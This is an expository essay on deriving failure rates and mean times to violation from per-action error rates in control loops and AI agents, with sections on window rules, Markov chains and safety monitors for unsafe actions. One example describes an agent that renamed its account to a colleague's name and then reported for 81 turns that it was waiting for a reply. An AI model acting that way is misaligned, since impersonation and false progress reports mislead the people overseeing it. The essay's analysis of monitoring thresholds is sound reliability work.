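# From per-action error rates to rates of unacceptable failure in AI agents

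## The quantities: action errors, windows and the time to a violation

An AI agent is a learned model together with the software that lets it act. It takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action, often many times in one run. An agent's *per-action error rate*, p, is the probability that a single action is wrong, averaged over everything that may have happened before it. Testers can estimate p by checking a sample of actions. People who deploy the agent usually want to know how often, per hour or per year, it will fail in a way they cannot accept. Engineers of real-time systems have worked on deriving such failure rates from error rates since the 1990s, for data streams and control loops. Their method also applies to AI agents, although its most convenient assumption, that errors are independent, fits agents less well.

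Suppose an agent gets one action in a hundred wrong. Assume for now that its errors are independent, so the chance of an error on one action does not depend on whether any other action was wrong. How often the agent fails unacceptably then depends on the failure rule, which defines what counts as unacceptable. If the agent moves money and one wrong transfer is a disaster, the first failure comes after 100 actions on average. If a correct action repairs the mistake before it, so that only two errors in a row do damage, the average wait is 10,100 actions, about a hundred times as long for the same error rate.

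### What counts as an action

An *action* is one step that someone can judge correct or erroneous, such as a tool call, one cycle of a control loop or one frame from a car's camera. An erroneous action is an *error*. Dependability engineers use "error" more broadly, for any deviation in a system's state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows their usage and distinguishes an error from its cause (a fault) and from a breach of the service's specification (a failure). The narrower sense is enough for counting.

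The error count still depends on what the checker marks as an error. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then clone it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions over 22 minutes. A checker who marks only the renaming and the misdirected message finds two errors, a rate of 2 percent. One who also marks every turn of waiting finds 83, a rate of 85 percent, and nearly all of them are consecutive. Both counts are defensible, so a limit on errors means little unless it specifies how errors are marked.

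### Rules for failure

A *window* is any *k* consecutive actions. Windows overlap, so with *k* = 4, actions 1 to 4 form one window and actions 2 to 5 form the next. A *window constraint* is a rule that no window of *k* actions may contain *a* or more errors. Three common failure rules fit this form, with different values of *a* and *k*. In the strings below, C is a correct action and E is an error.

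| Failure rule | a errors in k actions | A string that breaks it | A string that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error at all | a = 1, k = 1 | CCCCE | CCCCC |
| At most one error in any four actions | a = 2, k = 4 | CECCE | ECCCE |
| Never more than two errors in a row | a = 3, k = 3 | CCEEE | EECEECEE |

A ban on any error suits irreversible actions, such as disclosing a secret. For AI agents, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes a limit on the rate of unsafe actions over a longer rolling window, typically 10 to 100 steps, and gives 0.02 as an example threshold for safety-critical systems. A limit on consecutive errors suits a system that can keep working through a short gap, such as a tracker that misses an object for a frame or two.

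The last string in the table shows a weakness of the consecutive rule. Three quarters of the string's actions are errors, yet the pattern could continue forever without breaking the rule. Designers therefore combine rules. *From Iteration to System Failure* (Gujarati, Nasri and colleagues, 2019), a paper on periodic control systems, gives the example of a system that must keep its failed iterations to 5 percent and never fail more than twice in a row. An execution is acceptable only if it satisfies every rule.

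A *violation* is the moment at which a window first contains too many errors. Under the rule of at most one error in four, the string CCEECCC contains a single burst of two errors. Three different windows contain both errors, but the burst counts as one violation, which occurs on the fourth action.

The *mean time to first violation* is the expected number of actions, or hours, from a clean start to the first violation. Gujarati and colleagues define it assuming that the system stops there. The *violation rate* is the expected number of violations per action or per hour, and it suits an agent that keeps running after a violation. In *Analysis of Long-term Average Behaviors of Probabilistic Task Systems*, Cai, Phan and Thiagarajan (2024) take this long-run view of missed deadlines, whereas earlier analyses had mostly bounded the worst case. If the agent restarts with a clean record after each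 violation, and every restart is statistically alike, the violation rate is one divided by the mean time to first violation. If it continues with old errors still inside the window, the next violation can come sooner.

### Where window constraints come from

The idea came from scheduling. Engineers used to sort deadlines into hard ones, which a system must never miss, and soft ones, which it may miss in no particular pattern. In 1995 Hamdaoui and Ramanathan proposed an intermediate kind, the (m,k)-firm deadline. *Evaluating dynamic failure probability for streams with (m, k)-firm deadlines* (Hamdaoui and Ramanathan, 1997) defines it as a requirement that at least m out of any k consecutive customers in a stream meet their deadlines, where a customer is an item waiting for service, such as a packet. The paper calls a breach of this requirement a dynamic failure.

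Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001) generalized the idea in *Weakly hard real-time systems*. They argued that most systems with supposedly hard deadlines could miss some of them, provided the misses happen in a known and predictable way. They defined four constraints, which *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) restates and extends. Each applies to any k consecutive jobs, and they set, respectively, a maximum number of misses, a minimum number of hits, a maximum number of misses in a row, and a minimum number of hits in a row. The first two are equivalent. The fourth has no counterpart in the table above, and would suit a system that needs several good cycles in a row to recover.

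The notation is a trap. Gujarati and colleagues write (m,k) for at *least* m successes in any k iterations, as Hamdaoui and Ramanathan did. In *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking the safety of weakly hard systems, (m,K) means at *most* m misses in any K. So (3,4) permits one error in four actions under the first convention and three under the second. To translate the first convention into "a errors in k actions", use

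a = k − m + 1,

because a window with fewer than m successes has more than k − m errors. Under the second convention a is simply m + 1.

Gujarati and colleagues illustrate their own convention with the rule (2,5) and the string 010100100, in which 1 marks a success. Here a = 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. Each of the first four complete windows contains two successes, the minimum required. The fifth, 00100, contains one success and four errors, so the violation occurs on the ninth iteration.

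### The first error, when errors are independent

Two results need nothing beyond independence. The chance that N actions in a row are all correct is

(1 − p)^N.

At p = 0.01, the probability of making no errors is 50.5 percent over 68 actions and 49.98 percent over 69. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 is therefore more likely than not to have made an error by its 69th action.

The mean time to the first error, T, is 1/p actions. The agent always takes one action, and with probability 1 − p that action is correct and the expected wait from there is again T. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p, or 100 actions at p = 0.01. Most runs make an error sooner than that. Only 37 percent get through 100 actions without one, but a minority of very long runs pulls the mean up.

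The same reasoning applies to two errors in a row. The first error takes 1/p actions on average, and one more action shows whether a second follows. At p = 0.01, each such attempt takes 101 actions on average and ends in a second error with probability 0.01, so the mean wait is 101/0.01 = 10,100 actions. Larger windows require more complex calculations, but exact methods exist for them.

The *hazard* is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If errors are independent, the hazard for the first error is p at every step. A constant hazard produces a half-life. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord pointed out that under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. At p = 0.01, the agent completes 69 actions without an error about half the time and 138 actions about a quarter of the time.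 Ord measured task length in minutes of human working time, so his half-life can't be converted to a per-action rate without further data.

The choice of N also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number the agent takes, and note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. With p = 0.01, the formula gives an 82 percent chance of no error over 20 actions and 45 percent over 80. If N is taken from the log of a troubled run, it includes extra actions caused by earlier errors, but the formula assumes that errors have no consequences.

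### Average and conditional error rates

The rate p is an average. A *conditional error rate* is the probability that an action is wrong given what happened before it, for instance given that the previous action was wrong. If errors are independent, the two rates are equal. Otherwise, p alone does not determine the time to a violation, and this can happen in at least two quite different ways.

One is that an error can make another error more likely. If p stays at 0.01 but the chance of an error right after an error is 30 percent, the chance of an error after a correct action must fall to about 0.7 percent. Starting from a correct action, the first error then takes 141 actions on average, compared with 100 under independence. Two errors in a row take (141 + 1)/0.3, or about 475 actions, compared with 10,100 under independence. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the time to the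 first error by a factor of 1.4 and overestimates the time to two in a row by a factor of 21.

The other way is that tasks differ. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1 percent of actions in easy tasks and 1.9 percent in hard ones, with half its actions in each, and that errors within each task are independent. The average is again 1 percent. A run that is equally likely to be on easy or hard tasks, and stays with one kind throughout, has a 60 percent chance of getting through 69 actions without an error, against 50 percent if every task had the average rate. Most of the runs that get through are on easy tasks, so the hazard at that point is only about 0.5 percent, half what it was at the start, even though the error rate within each task stayed the same.

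The mean time to a violation also differs here from the average number of actions per violation. Averaged over the two kinds of run, the mean wait for two errors in a row is about 502,000 actions, and the easy tasks contribute nearly all of it. An agent that divides its actions equally between the two kinds, with a clean restart after each violation, produces such a pair about once every 5,600 actions, and nearly all of these pairs occur in the hard tasks. If errors were independent and occurred at the average rate, both figures would be 10,100. An operator who used the mean wait to predict how often violations occur would underestimate their frequency by a factor of about 90.

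This confusion has already caused problems in research on AI agents. Researchers plot an agent's success rate against the time that tasks take a human, and infer the hazard from the shape of the curve. Ord first found a constant hazard adequate, then concluded in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, also produces an apparently falling hazard. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty and fitted the usual curve to the results. The fitted shape parameter was 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard and anything lower means a falling one.

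Zhao's objection looks right, and it applies to any single rate pooled over many tasks. But it does not show that hazards within a task are constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which suggests that the hazard rises during a run.

### Hours and fleets

An error rate per action is not enough to compare two systems that act at different speeds. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 267 an hour. A control loop running at 100 cycles a second, the frequency in one of Gujarati and colleagues' examples, takes 360,000 an hour. If the agent's error rate is 1 in 100 and the loop's is 1 in 100,000, the loop is a thousand times more reliable per action but makes its first error sooner, after about 17 minutes on average compared with 22 for the agent.

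At 267 actions an hour, a mean wait of 10,100 actions is about 38 hours. A thousand such agents, each restarting clean after a violation, would produce about 26 violations an hour. If each error has a 30 percent chance of being followed by another, the mean wait is under two hours and the thousand agents would produce more than 500 violations an hour.

Hardware engineers state such rates in *FIT* (failures in time), the expected number of failures in a billion operating hours, or 10^9 divided by the mean time to failure in hours. Gujarati and colleagues motivate the unit with a fleet of a million autonomous cars, each driving five hours a day, of which fewer than ten a year may break down from electromagnetic interference. The fleet drives 1.825 billion hours a year, so the limit is about 5.5 FIT per car. The single agent with a violation every 38 hours fails at about 26 million FIT. Violations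 per hour or per thousand runs are easier to read for agents that fail this often.

The expected number of violations across a fleet is the sum of the expected numbers for each agent, whether or not the agents fail independently. This sum does not show when the violations will happen. If one condition, such as a hard task or a shared model, makes many agents err together (a *common cause*), a fleet that averages ten violations a year may have none for several years and then dozens in an afternoon.

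## A control loop that tolerates a few failed cycles

A control loop measures the state of a machine, computes a correction and applies it, many times a second. Gujarati and colleagues begin with a loop that runs 100 cycles a second and errs in at most one cycle in ten billion, so p = 10^-10. The errors come from outside the software, when electromagnetic interference delays or corrupts a message and the actuator gets a late or wrong command.

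If one erroneous cycle counts as a failure, the mean time to first violation is 1/p, or 10^10 cycles. At 100 cycles a second, that is 10^8 seconds, or about 27,800 hours, which gives a failure rate of 36,000 FIT. This is far too high for a critical subsystem, for which the example requirement in the paper's slides is a failure probability below 10^-9 per hour, or 1 FIT. In the fleet of a million cars described above, 36,000 FIT would mean about 66,000 breakdowns a year.

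But a well-designed loop seldom fails because of one bad cycle. The actuator can reuse its last command, and the machine keeps moving roughly as intended for another hundredth of a second. If the loop works as long as any four consecutive cycles contain at most one error, then with the same p the rate drops by a factor of 3.3 billion, to 1.08 × 10^-5 FIT. The fleet would then have one such breakdown about every 50,000 years.

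### Two errors within k cycles

The second figure follows from a short exact formula. Suppose a violation is two errors within k cycles, and errors are independent. As with two errors in a row, the first error takes 1/p cycles on average. After that, what matters is the gap from each error to the next. If the gap is k − 1 cycles or less, both errors fit in one window and the loop has failed. The probability of such a short gap is

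s = 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1),

because the only way to avoid it is to have k − 1 correct cycles in a row. It takes 1/s gaps on average to get a short one, and the average gap is 1/p cycles. (The last gap is shorter than average and the earlier ones are longer, but by Wald's identity the two effects cancel.) The mean time to first violation is therefore

1/p + 1/(p(1 − (1 − p)^(k−1))).

For the loop, k = 4 and s is almost exactly 3p, so the mean is about 1/(3p²), or 3.3 × 10^19 cycles. That is 9.3 × 10^13 hours (1.08 × 10^-5 FIT), or about ten billion years. Something other than interference will stop the loop long before then, so Gujarati and colleagues treat the result as the rate for one subsystem, which engineers combine with the rates of the others.

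*On a Waiting Time Distribution in a Sequence of Bernoulli Trials* (Koutras, 1996) derives the same mean by a different method, using a recurrence for the probability that cycle n completes the first close pair. The polynomial that Gujarati and colleagues give for the four-cycle rule also reduces exactly to this mean.

A smaller example is easier to follow by hand. For the requirement "at most one error in any three cycles" with p = 0.1, the formula gives 10 + 10/0.19 = 62.63 cycles. The two general methods below should give the same number.

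### What each extra tolerated error buys

For rules that tolerate more errors there is a good approximation when p is small. A violation on a given cycle needs an error there, which has probability p, and a − 1 errors among the k − 1 cycles before it. There are C(k − 1, a − 1) ways to place those earlier errors, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and each has probability of about p^(a−1). The violation rate per cycle is then about

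C(k − 1, a − 1) p^a.

The approximation holds as long as a typical window contains no errors at all, which means that kp must be well below 1.

Raising a by one multiplies the mean wait by about a/((k − a)p). The 1/p in this factor is the important part. Each extra tolerated error means that one more rare event has to happen within the same few cycles. For a loop with p = 10^-10 each step is worth billions, while at p = 0.01 it is worth tens or hundreds:

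| Errors allowed in any four cycles | a | FIT at 100 Hz, p = 10^-10 | Mean wait at p = 0.01, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 36,000 | 100 |
| One | 2 | 1.08 × 10^-5 | 3,467 |
| Two | 3 | 1.08 × 10^-15 | 341,248 |
| Three | 4 | 3.6 × 10^-26 | 101,010,100 |

The choice of failure rule can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Gujarati and colleagues discuss an inverted pendulum, which is a rod that a controller keeps balanced upright. Theirs has a mass of 0.5 kg, a length of 20 cm and a control cycle of 10 ms. Earlier work in control theory showed that it stays stable in the long run if at least 76.51 percent of cycles succeed. If a designer wrote this as "at least 766 successes in any 1,000 cycles", the rule would permit 234 failed cycles in a row, although the pendulum would certainly fall after 33.

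The paper offers two repairs, both of which protect the pendulum. The designer can add a short rule requiring at least one success in any four cycles, or replace the long rule with a stricter one requiring at least four successes in any five. With p = 10^-10, the long rule contributes almost nothing to the combined rate, because it takes 235 errors to break it. Four errors in a row break the short rule, so the combined rate is about p^4, or 10^-40 per cycle. Under the stricter single rule, two errors in five cycles count as a violation, and the rate is 4p², or 4 × 10^-20. This rate is 4 × 10^20 times as high for the same pendulum and the same errors, only because the designer chose a simpler description of what the pendulum can survive.

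### A Markov chain that remembers recent cycles

The most general of the three methods in the 2019 paper uses a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the state is the record of the last k outcomes. Each cycle drops the oldest outcome and adds a new one. The chain starts from k correct cycles. Every state that breaks the rule is *absorbing*, meaning the chain never leaves it. The mean number of steps the chain takes to reach one of these states is the mean time to first violation.

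With "at most one error in three" there are eight possible records. Four of them contain two or more errors and are absorbing. The other four, with the newest outcome on the right, are CCC, CCE, CEC and ECC. The last of these behaves exactly like CCC, since its error drops out of the window at the next step. That leaves three unknown waiting times: T0 from CCC, T1 from CCE and T2 from CEC. At p = 0.1 they satisfy

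T0 = 1 + 0.9 T0 + 0.1 T1

T1 = 1 + 0.9 T2

T2 = 1 + 0.9 T0.

In the second and third equations, an error ends the run, so only the correct outcome adds further waiting time. Substituting gives T1 = 1.9 + 0.81 T0, then T0 = 1.19 + 0.981 T0, and finally T0 = 1.19/0.019 = 62.63.

A full record of k outcomes needs 2^k states, which is impractical for a window of 100 because it would take about 10^30. Gujarati and colleagues shrink the chain by storing only the positions of the recent errors. If the rule allows two errors in 100 cycles, about 10,000 states are enough. When the rule requires only a few successes, they store the positions of the successes instead.

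The method's main advantage is that, unlike the other two, it does not assume errors are independent. A second Markov chain describes the system itself, and the probability of an error can differ between its states, for example by being higher just after an error.

### Li's equations

When errors are independent, *A Martingale Approach to the Study of Occurrence of Sequence Patterns* (Li, 1980) gives a way to write the equations without building a chain. The method is to list every short string of outcomes that completes a violation, then work out how long it takes for any of them to appear. For "at most one error in three", the strings are EE and ECE.

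Pozdnyakov and Steele (2017), in *Scan Statistics*, explain the method with an imaginary casino that pays fair odds, so a winning one-dollar bet on an event of probability 0.1 pays ten dollars. Before each cycle, a new gambler bets one dollar on an error. If he wins, he bets all ten dollars on an error in the next cycle. These gamblers form a team that bets on EE, and a second team bets on ECE in the same way. Everyone stops at the first violation.

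By then each team has brought in one dollar per cycle. Because the odds are fair, the average amount a team holds at the end equals the average amount it brought in, which is T, the mean time to first violation. The amount a team holds at the end depends only on which string ended the run.

If EE ended it, the EE team has one gambler with $100, who won twice, and the newest gambler with $10, so it holds $110. The ECE team has only its newest gambler's $10. If ECE ended it, the EE team holds $10. The ECE team has a gambler who won all three bets, at odds of 10, 1.11 and 10, and therefore has $111.1. With the newest gambler's $10, the team holds $121.1. Let x be the probability that EE comes first. Then

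T = 110x + 10(1 − x)

T = 10x + 121.1(1 − x).

The solution is x = 0.526 and T = 62.63.

ECE and EEC are equally likely in any given three cycles, but the mean wait is 121.1 cycles for ECE and 111.1 for EEC. The 10-cycle difference corresponds to the newest gambler's $10, which comes from overlap: the last E of one ECE can be the first E of another. Occurrences of ECE therefore tend to bunch together, with longer waits between the bunches.

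Gujarati and colleagues work the same example with three strings, adding CEE. This string is redundant because it contains EE. Li's method assumes that no listed string contains another, but the extra string doesn't change T here. The paper also describes the remaining unknowns in the equations as waiting times for the individual strings, but they are probabilities, like x above, and add up to one. This mistake doesn't affect the result either. The method is closely related to the previous one, since Gerber and Li (1981), in *The Occurrence of Sequence Patterns in Repeated Experiments and Hitting Times*, studied such waits as the time a Markov chain takes to reach a given state.

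### How far the exact methods go

Both exact methods are practical only for fairly short windows. Gujarati and colleagues gave each calculation an hour on a machine with 48 cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory. For the hardest rules, which tolerate errors in about half the window, the Markov chain reached k = 11 and Li's equations reached k = 15.

The second limit comes from the number of strings. A minimal string begins and ends with an error and contains exactly a errors, and there are C(k − 1, a − 1) such strings. The small-p rule amounts to counting them. With k = 15 and a = 9, there are 3,003 strings and the same number of equations. With k = 20 and a = 11, there are 92,378. Rules that tolerate only one or two errors produce far fewer strings, so the exact methods can handle longer windows for these rules.

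Rounding is a less obvious problem. For "at most two errors in four" at p = 10^-10, the true mean time to failure is 3.33 × 10^29 cycles. PRISM, the model-checking program that Gujarati and colleagues used to solve their Markov chains, normally improves an answer step by step until it barely changes. It did not converge with its default settings, and with tighter settings it stopped at 1.21 × 10^17, too low by a factor of almost three trillion. Exact arithmetic gave the right answer but took much longer. The small-p rule, 1/(3p³), also gives 3.33 × 10^29 and can be worked out by hand.

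An answer that understates the system's safety is at least cautious, but rounding can also overstate it. When Gujarati and colleagues solved a ten-cycle rule with ten digits of precision, one of the FIT rates was 2.2 percent too low. With twenty digits, the error fell below a thousandth of a percent.

### The approximation for long windows

The third method handles windows of 1,000 cycles. It first appeared in a 2017 paper by Gujarati, Nasri and Brandenburg, *Lower-Bounding the MTTF for Systems with (m, k) Constraints*. It is meant to give a figure that never exceeds the true mean time to failure (MTTF), so that designers who rely on it don't overestimate the system's reliability.

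The first violation happens on cycle n if three conditions hold:

- cycle n is an error;
- exactly a − 1 of the k − 1 cycles before it are errors;
- the first n − 1 cycles contain no violation.

The method computes the three probabilities separately and multiplies them. The first two are easy to compute, but the third takes too much computation to find exactly, since n can exceed 10^50. The method instead uses a published lower bound that splits the run into overlapping blocks. It then multiplies each n by its probability and adds up the results, using a sample of values of n and rounding down between them. For "at most seven errors in ten" with p = 10^-7 and a 10 ms cycle, about 5,000 sample points give a mean of 2.34 × 10^55 ms.

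The multiplication is a mistake because the second and third conditions concern some of the same cycles. A recent stretch with a − 1 errors makes it less likely that the run has been free of violations, so the chance that both conditions hold is smaller than the product of their probabilities.

For example, if two errors in a row violate the rule and p = 0.1, the first violation can occur on the third cycle only after one correct cycle and two errors (CEE). The probability of that sequence is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and Koutras's recurrence gives the same value. The method instead multiplies 0.1 for an error on cycle 3, 0.1 for an error on cycle 2, and 0.99 for no violation in the first two cycles. The product is 0.0099, which is 10 percent too high. The 2017 paper calls this product a lower bound and the 2019 paper treats it as exact, but here it exceeds the exact probability.

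Later cycles don't cancel the excess. The probabilities of a first violation on cycle 2, cycle 3 and so on must add up to 1, but here the products add up to 1.09. Applying the whole procedure to this rule, including the block bound, with a sample point at every cycle gives a mean of about 114 cycles. The exact mean is 110, so the supposed lower bound is too high. Sampling only every ten cycles after cycle 100 hides the problem, because the extra rounding down lowers the result to about 109.

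In every reported comparison, the approximation erred on the safe side. In 2017, Gujarati and colleagues simulated rules with a = 3 and windows of five, seven and ten cycles, for p from 0.1 down to 0.0001. The approximation was always below the simulated mean and of roughly the same size. In the 2019 comparison with exact answers, it was again always an underestimate.

The block bound is the reason. Each block covers k + 3 cycles but moves the run forward by only four, so the bound charges for many of the same dangerous patterns more than once. When p is small, this loss is easy to work out. The procedure returns about

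16/(3 + k/a)²

of the true mean, before any loss from sampling. For "at most seven errors in ten" the fraction is 0.89. The small-p rule puts the true mean at 2.78 × 10^55 ms, and the published 2.34 × 10^55 is 0.84 of that, so sampling accounts for the remaining few percent.

The fraction falls quickly when the rule tolerates few errors in a long window. It is 0.40 for "at most two errors in ten". For "at least 90 successes in any 100", the kind of rule for which Gujarati and colleagues recommend the method, it is 0.11, and for "at least 98 in any 100" it is 0.012. In long windows that tolerate few errors, the method is safe but can be very pessimistic. Gujarati and colleagues observed that accuracy gets worse as the rule gets stricter, and reported errors above 50 percent for some windows of up to 12 cycles. But the fractions above contradict their claim that the approximation stays within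 a factor of two of the exact answer, and their conclusion, drawn from short windows, that it is reasonably accurate for long ones.

### A simpler bound

There is an easier way to get a lower bound when errors are independent, and its proof holds. If no violation has happened yet, recent cycles are, if anything, less likely to contain errors than cycles picked at random. So the hazard on any cycle is at most p times the probability of a − 1 or more errors in k − 1 cycles. (Harris's inequality, a standard result about independent trials, makes this rigorous.) The mean time to first violation is therefore at least

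1/(p × P(at least a − 1 errors in k − 1 cycles)).

The probability in the denominator is binomial, and a spreadsheet can compute it even for a window of 1,000 cycles. The small-p rule replaces this probability with a slightly larger value, so the rule's estimate of the mean is also a lower bound, though a weaker one.

*A Martingale Approach to Scan Statistics* (Pozdnyakov, Glaz and colleagues, 2005) uses Li's method to compute means for several windows, and both can be checked against these means. The first row of the table is the worked example above.

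| Violation | p | Small-p rule | Binomial bound | Exact mean, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in 3 | 0.1 | 50 | 53 | 63 |
| 3 errors in 5 | 0.05 | 1,333 | 1,427 | 1,608 |
| 3 errors in 10 | 0.01 | 27,778 | 29,106 | 30,822 |
| 4 errors in 20 | 0.05 | 165 | 301 | 482 |

In the last row, a window contains one error on average, so p is too large for either formula to be accurate. The small-p rule is too low by a factor of almost three, and the binomial bound by a factor of 1.6.

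Designers often need the chance of a violation within a given period as well as the mean wait for one. When violations are rare, the wait is close to exponential, so the hazard is nearly constant. For three errors in five at p = 0.05, Pozdnyakov and colleagues found a mean of 1,608.4 cycles and a standard deviation of 1,604.8, which would be equal if the wait were exponential in continuous time. The chance of a violation within n cycles is then about 1 − exp(−n/T), where T is the mean wait in cycles. For three errors in ten at p = 0.01, this gives 15.0 percent over 5,000 cycles, in line with the bounds Pozdnyakov and colleagues report. The approximation is less accurate when violations are frequent. For four errors in 20 at p = 0.05, their exponential approximation gives 9.1 percent over 50 cycles, while the true value is between 7.7 and 7.9 percent.

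### When a worst-case p covers dependent errors

Interference comes in bursts, so errors in a control loop are not obviously independent. Gujarati and colleagues argue that the formulas for independent errors still apply if p is a worst-case figure. They compute p as an upper bound from the peak rate of faults and use the same value for every cycle. The 2017 paper also argues that errors can be treated as independent because the calculation of p ignores whether earlier cycles failed.

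This works only under a stricter condition than the papers state. Each cycle's error rate must be at most p given any possible history, including one full of recent errors, and not just on average across histories.

The stricter condition is enough because the real loop can be compared with an imaginary one whose errors are independent and have probability p. In each cycle, both loops use the same new random number between 0 and 1. The real loop errs if the number is below its current error probability, which may depend on its history, and the imaginary loop errs if the number is below p. If the real probability never exceeds p, every error in the real loop is also an error in the imaginary one. The real loop therefore cannot break a window constraint before the imaginary one does, so the mean time calculated for the imaginary loop is a lower bound for the real one.

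A low average error rate does not give the same protection. Suppose the loop from the start of this section still errs in one cycle in ten billion on average, but interference often lasts longer than 10 ms, so that an error is followed by another half the time. New bursts then begin at a rate of about 0.5 × 10^-10 per cycle, and half of them immediately produce a second error. Violations of the rule of at most one error in four cycles therefore occur at about 0.25 × 10^-10 per cycle, or 9,000 FIT, compared with 1.08 × 10^-5 FIT from the formula for independent errors. Tolerating an error now reduces the failure rate by a factor of four, rather than the 3.3 billion calculated for independent errors.

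The peak-rate method can meet the condition for the errors it was designed for. If p assumes the worst possible interference on every cycle, it already accounts for bursts. The method would fail for a fault that outlasts the cycle in which it occurs, such as a controller that crashes and stays down, unless p accounts for that too. The condition is much harder to meet in learned systems, where an error can change the inputs to every later action.

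A worst-case p can also be valid but useless. In the burst example, the error probability after an error is 0.5, so a valid worst-case p is at least 0.5. The formula for two errors in four cycles then guarantees a mean time to failure of only 4.3 cycles, or 43 milliseconds, while the loop's actual mean is about 111,000 hours. To get close to that figure, an engineer has to give the Markov chain separate error probabilities for cycles that follow a correct cycle and cycles that follow an error.

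## An AI agent with a limit on unsafe actions

The control-loop formulas apply to a language-model agent once it has a written failure rule. *Beyond Component Testing* provides one candidate, a limit on the rate of unsafe actions, with an example threshold of 0.02 in a rolling window of 10 to 100 steps. An action is unsafe if it breaks a safety constraint or exceeds the agent's authority, and a rate above the threshold triggers escalation and revalidation of the agent. Nobody has calibrated this threshold. The rule does not cover actions that break a hard constraint, because the monitor should block them immediately, whatever the rate.

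In this section an error is an unsafe action.

### One threshold, three rules

Because a window contains a whole number of errors, the lowest error rate that triggers escalation under a 2 percent limit depends on the window's length. In a window of 10 steps, one error triggers escalation, at a rate of 10 percent. In a window of 50, one error is exactly 2 percent, which does not exceed the limit, so escalation takes two errors, or 4 percent. In a window of 100, it takes three, or 3 percent.

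The rule for when to escalate is easy to misapply. *Beyond Component Testing* illustrates it with agents that help set up industrial drives. The agents make two unsafe recommendations within 25 steps, and the monitor escalates because the rate is 0.08. But it should have escalated after the first, because one unsafe recommendation in 25 steps is a rate of 0.04, twice the limit of 0.02.

To see how much the window length matters, suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe. These numbers are illustrative. The fleet column is for 1,000 such agents, each assumed to restart with a clean record after a violation. The rows for two errors use the same closed-form formula as the control loop.

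| Window, in steps | Errors that exceed 2 percent | Mean wait, in actions | Mean wait for one agent | Fleet of 1,000: one violation every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 hours | 18 seconds |
| 49 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 hours | 18 seconds |
| 50 | 2 | 21,900 | 110 hours | 6.6 minutes |
| 99 | 2 | 11,700 | 59 hours | 3.5 minutes |
| 100 | 3 | 235,000 | 1,175 hours | 70 minutes |

Lengthening the window from 49 steps to 50 multiplies the mean wait by 22. Going from 50 to 99 cuts it almost in half, because two errors are more likely to fall in the same window. Going from 99 to 100 multiplies it by 20. A designer who chooses 100 steps because it is a round number gets a rule 235 times as lenient as the 10-step version, even though the documentation says "2 percent" for both. Stating the rule as a number of errors in a number of actions would be clearer.

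### What the limit detects

A 2 percent limit on every window is also much stricter than a 2 percent limit on the long-run error rate. An agent that errs in 1 percent of its actions, half the stated limit, breaks the 50-step rule after 357 actions on average, or less than two hours. To go a year or more between violations, it would need an error rate of about 0.01 percent, at which the mean wait is 2.06 million actions, or 14 months.

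This may be what the designer wants, because *Beyond Component Testing* recommends the rate for spotting trends, and a warning system should go off before things get bad. The paper asks designers to test their thresholds on replayed or simulated runs, to measure how often the monitor blocks acceptable behaviour and how often it misses unsafe behaviour. The formula roughly estimates this trade-off before any testing. If an error rate of 0.001 is acceptable and 0.02 is not, the 50-step rule raises a false alarm about every 110 hours. An agent that starts at the unacceptable rate triggers the alarm after an average of 130 actions, or 39 minutes.

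If the monitor divides the number of errors by the number of actions so far, a single error in the first 49 actions of a session puts the rate above 2 percent. At p = 0.001, this happens in 4.8 percent of sessions. With one-hour sessions, this causes about five start-up alarms in the 110 hours the full-window rule takes to produce one alarm. Waiting until the session has 50 actions prevents these start-up alarms.

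All these waits assume independent errors. *Beyond Component Testing* warns that actions within one session usually violate this assumption, so the table is only a baseline. The paper does not calculate a time to violation for its rule. A search of arXiv also found no exact window calculation for language-model agents, though the search was narrow and such a calculation may exist under another name. The mathematics is available, since the mean wait for two errors has been in print since 1996.

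### Ord's model of fatal errors

Some errors are fatal to a task because the agent cannot recover from them. For these errors, the failure rule is the strictest one, a = 1, under which the agent succeeds only if it finishes the task without a fatal error. Ord applies this rule to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, using the constant-hazard model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

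METR's data consist of success rates on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time a skilled human typically needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds in 50 percent of attempts. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because it requires success in 80 percent of attempts.

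Ord supposes that a task consists of many subtasks, that the agent must pass all of them, and that the risk of failing is the same for every minute of human work. Let λ be the hazard per minute. The chance of getting through a task of t minutes is then

e^(−λt),

which is the continuous version of (1 − p)^N. It makes no difference how anyone divides the task. An hour's work carries the same risk as one task or as six tasks of ten minutes, if all six must succeed.

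To find the horizon for a success rate q, set e^(−λt) equal to q, which gives t = −ln(q)/λ. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon is therefore

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322.

The hazard cancels out, so every agent with a constant hazard should have an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon, however good or bad the agent is. As a check, an agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³ = 0.512 chance, or about one half, of completing all three.

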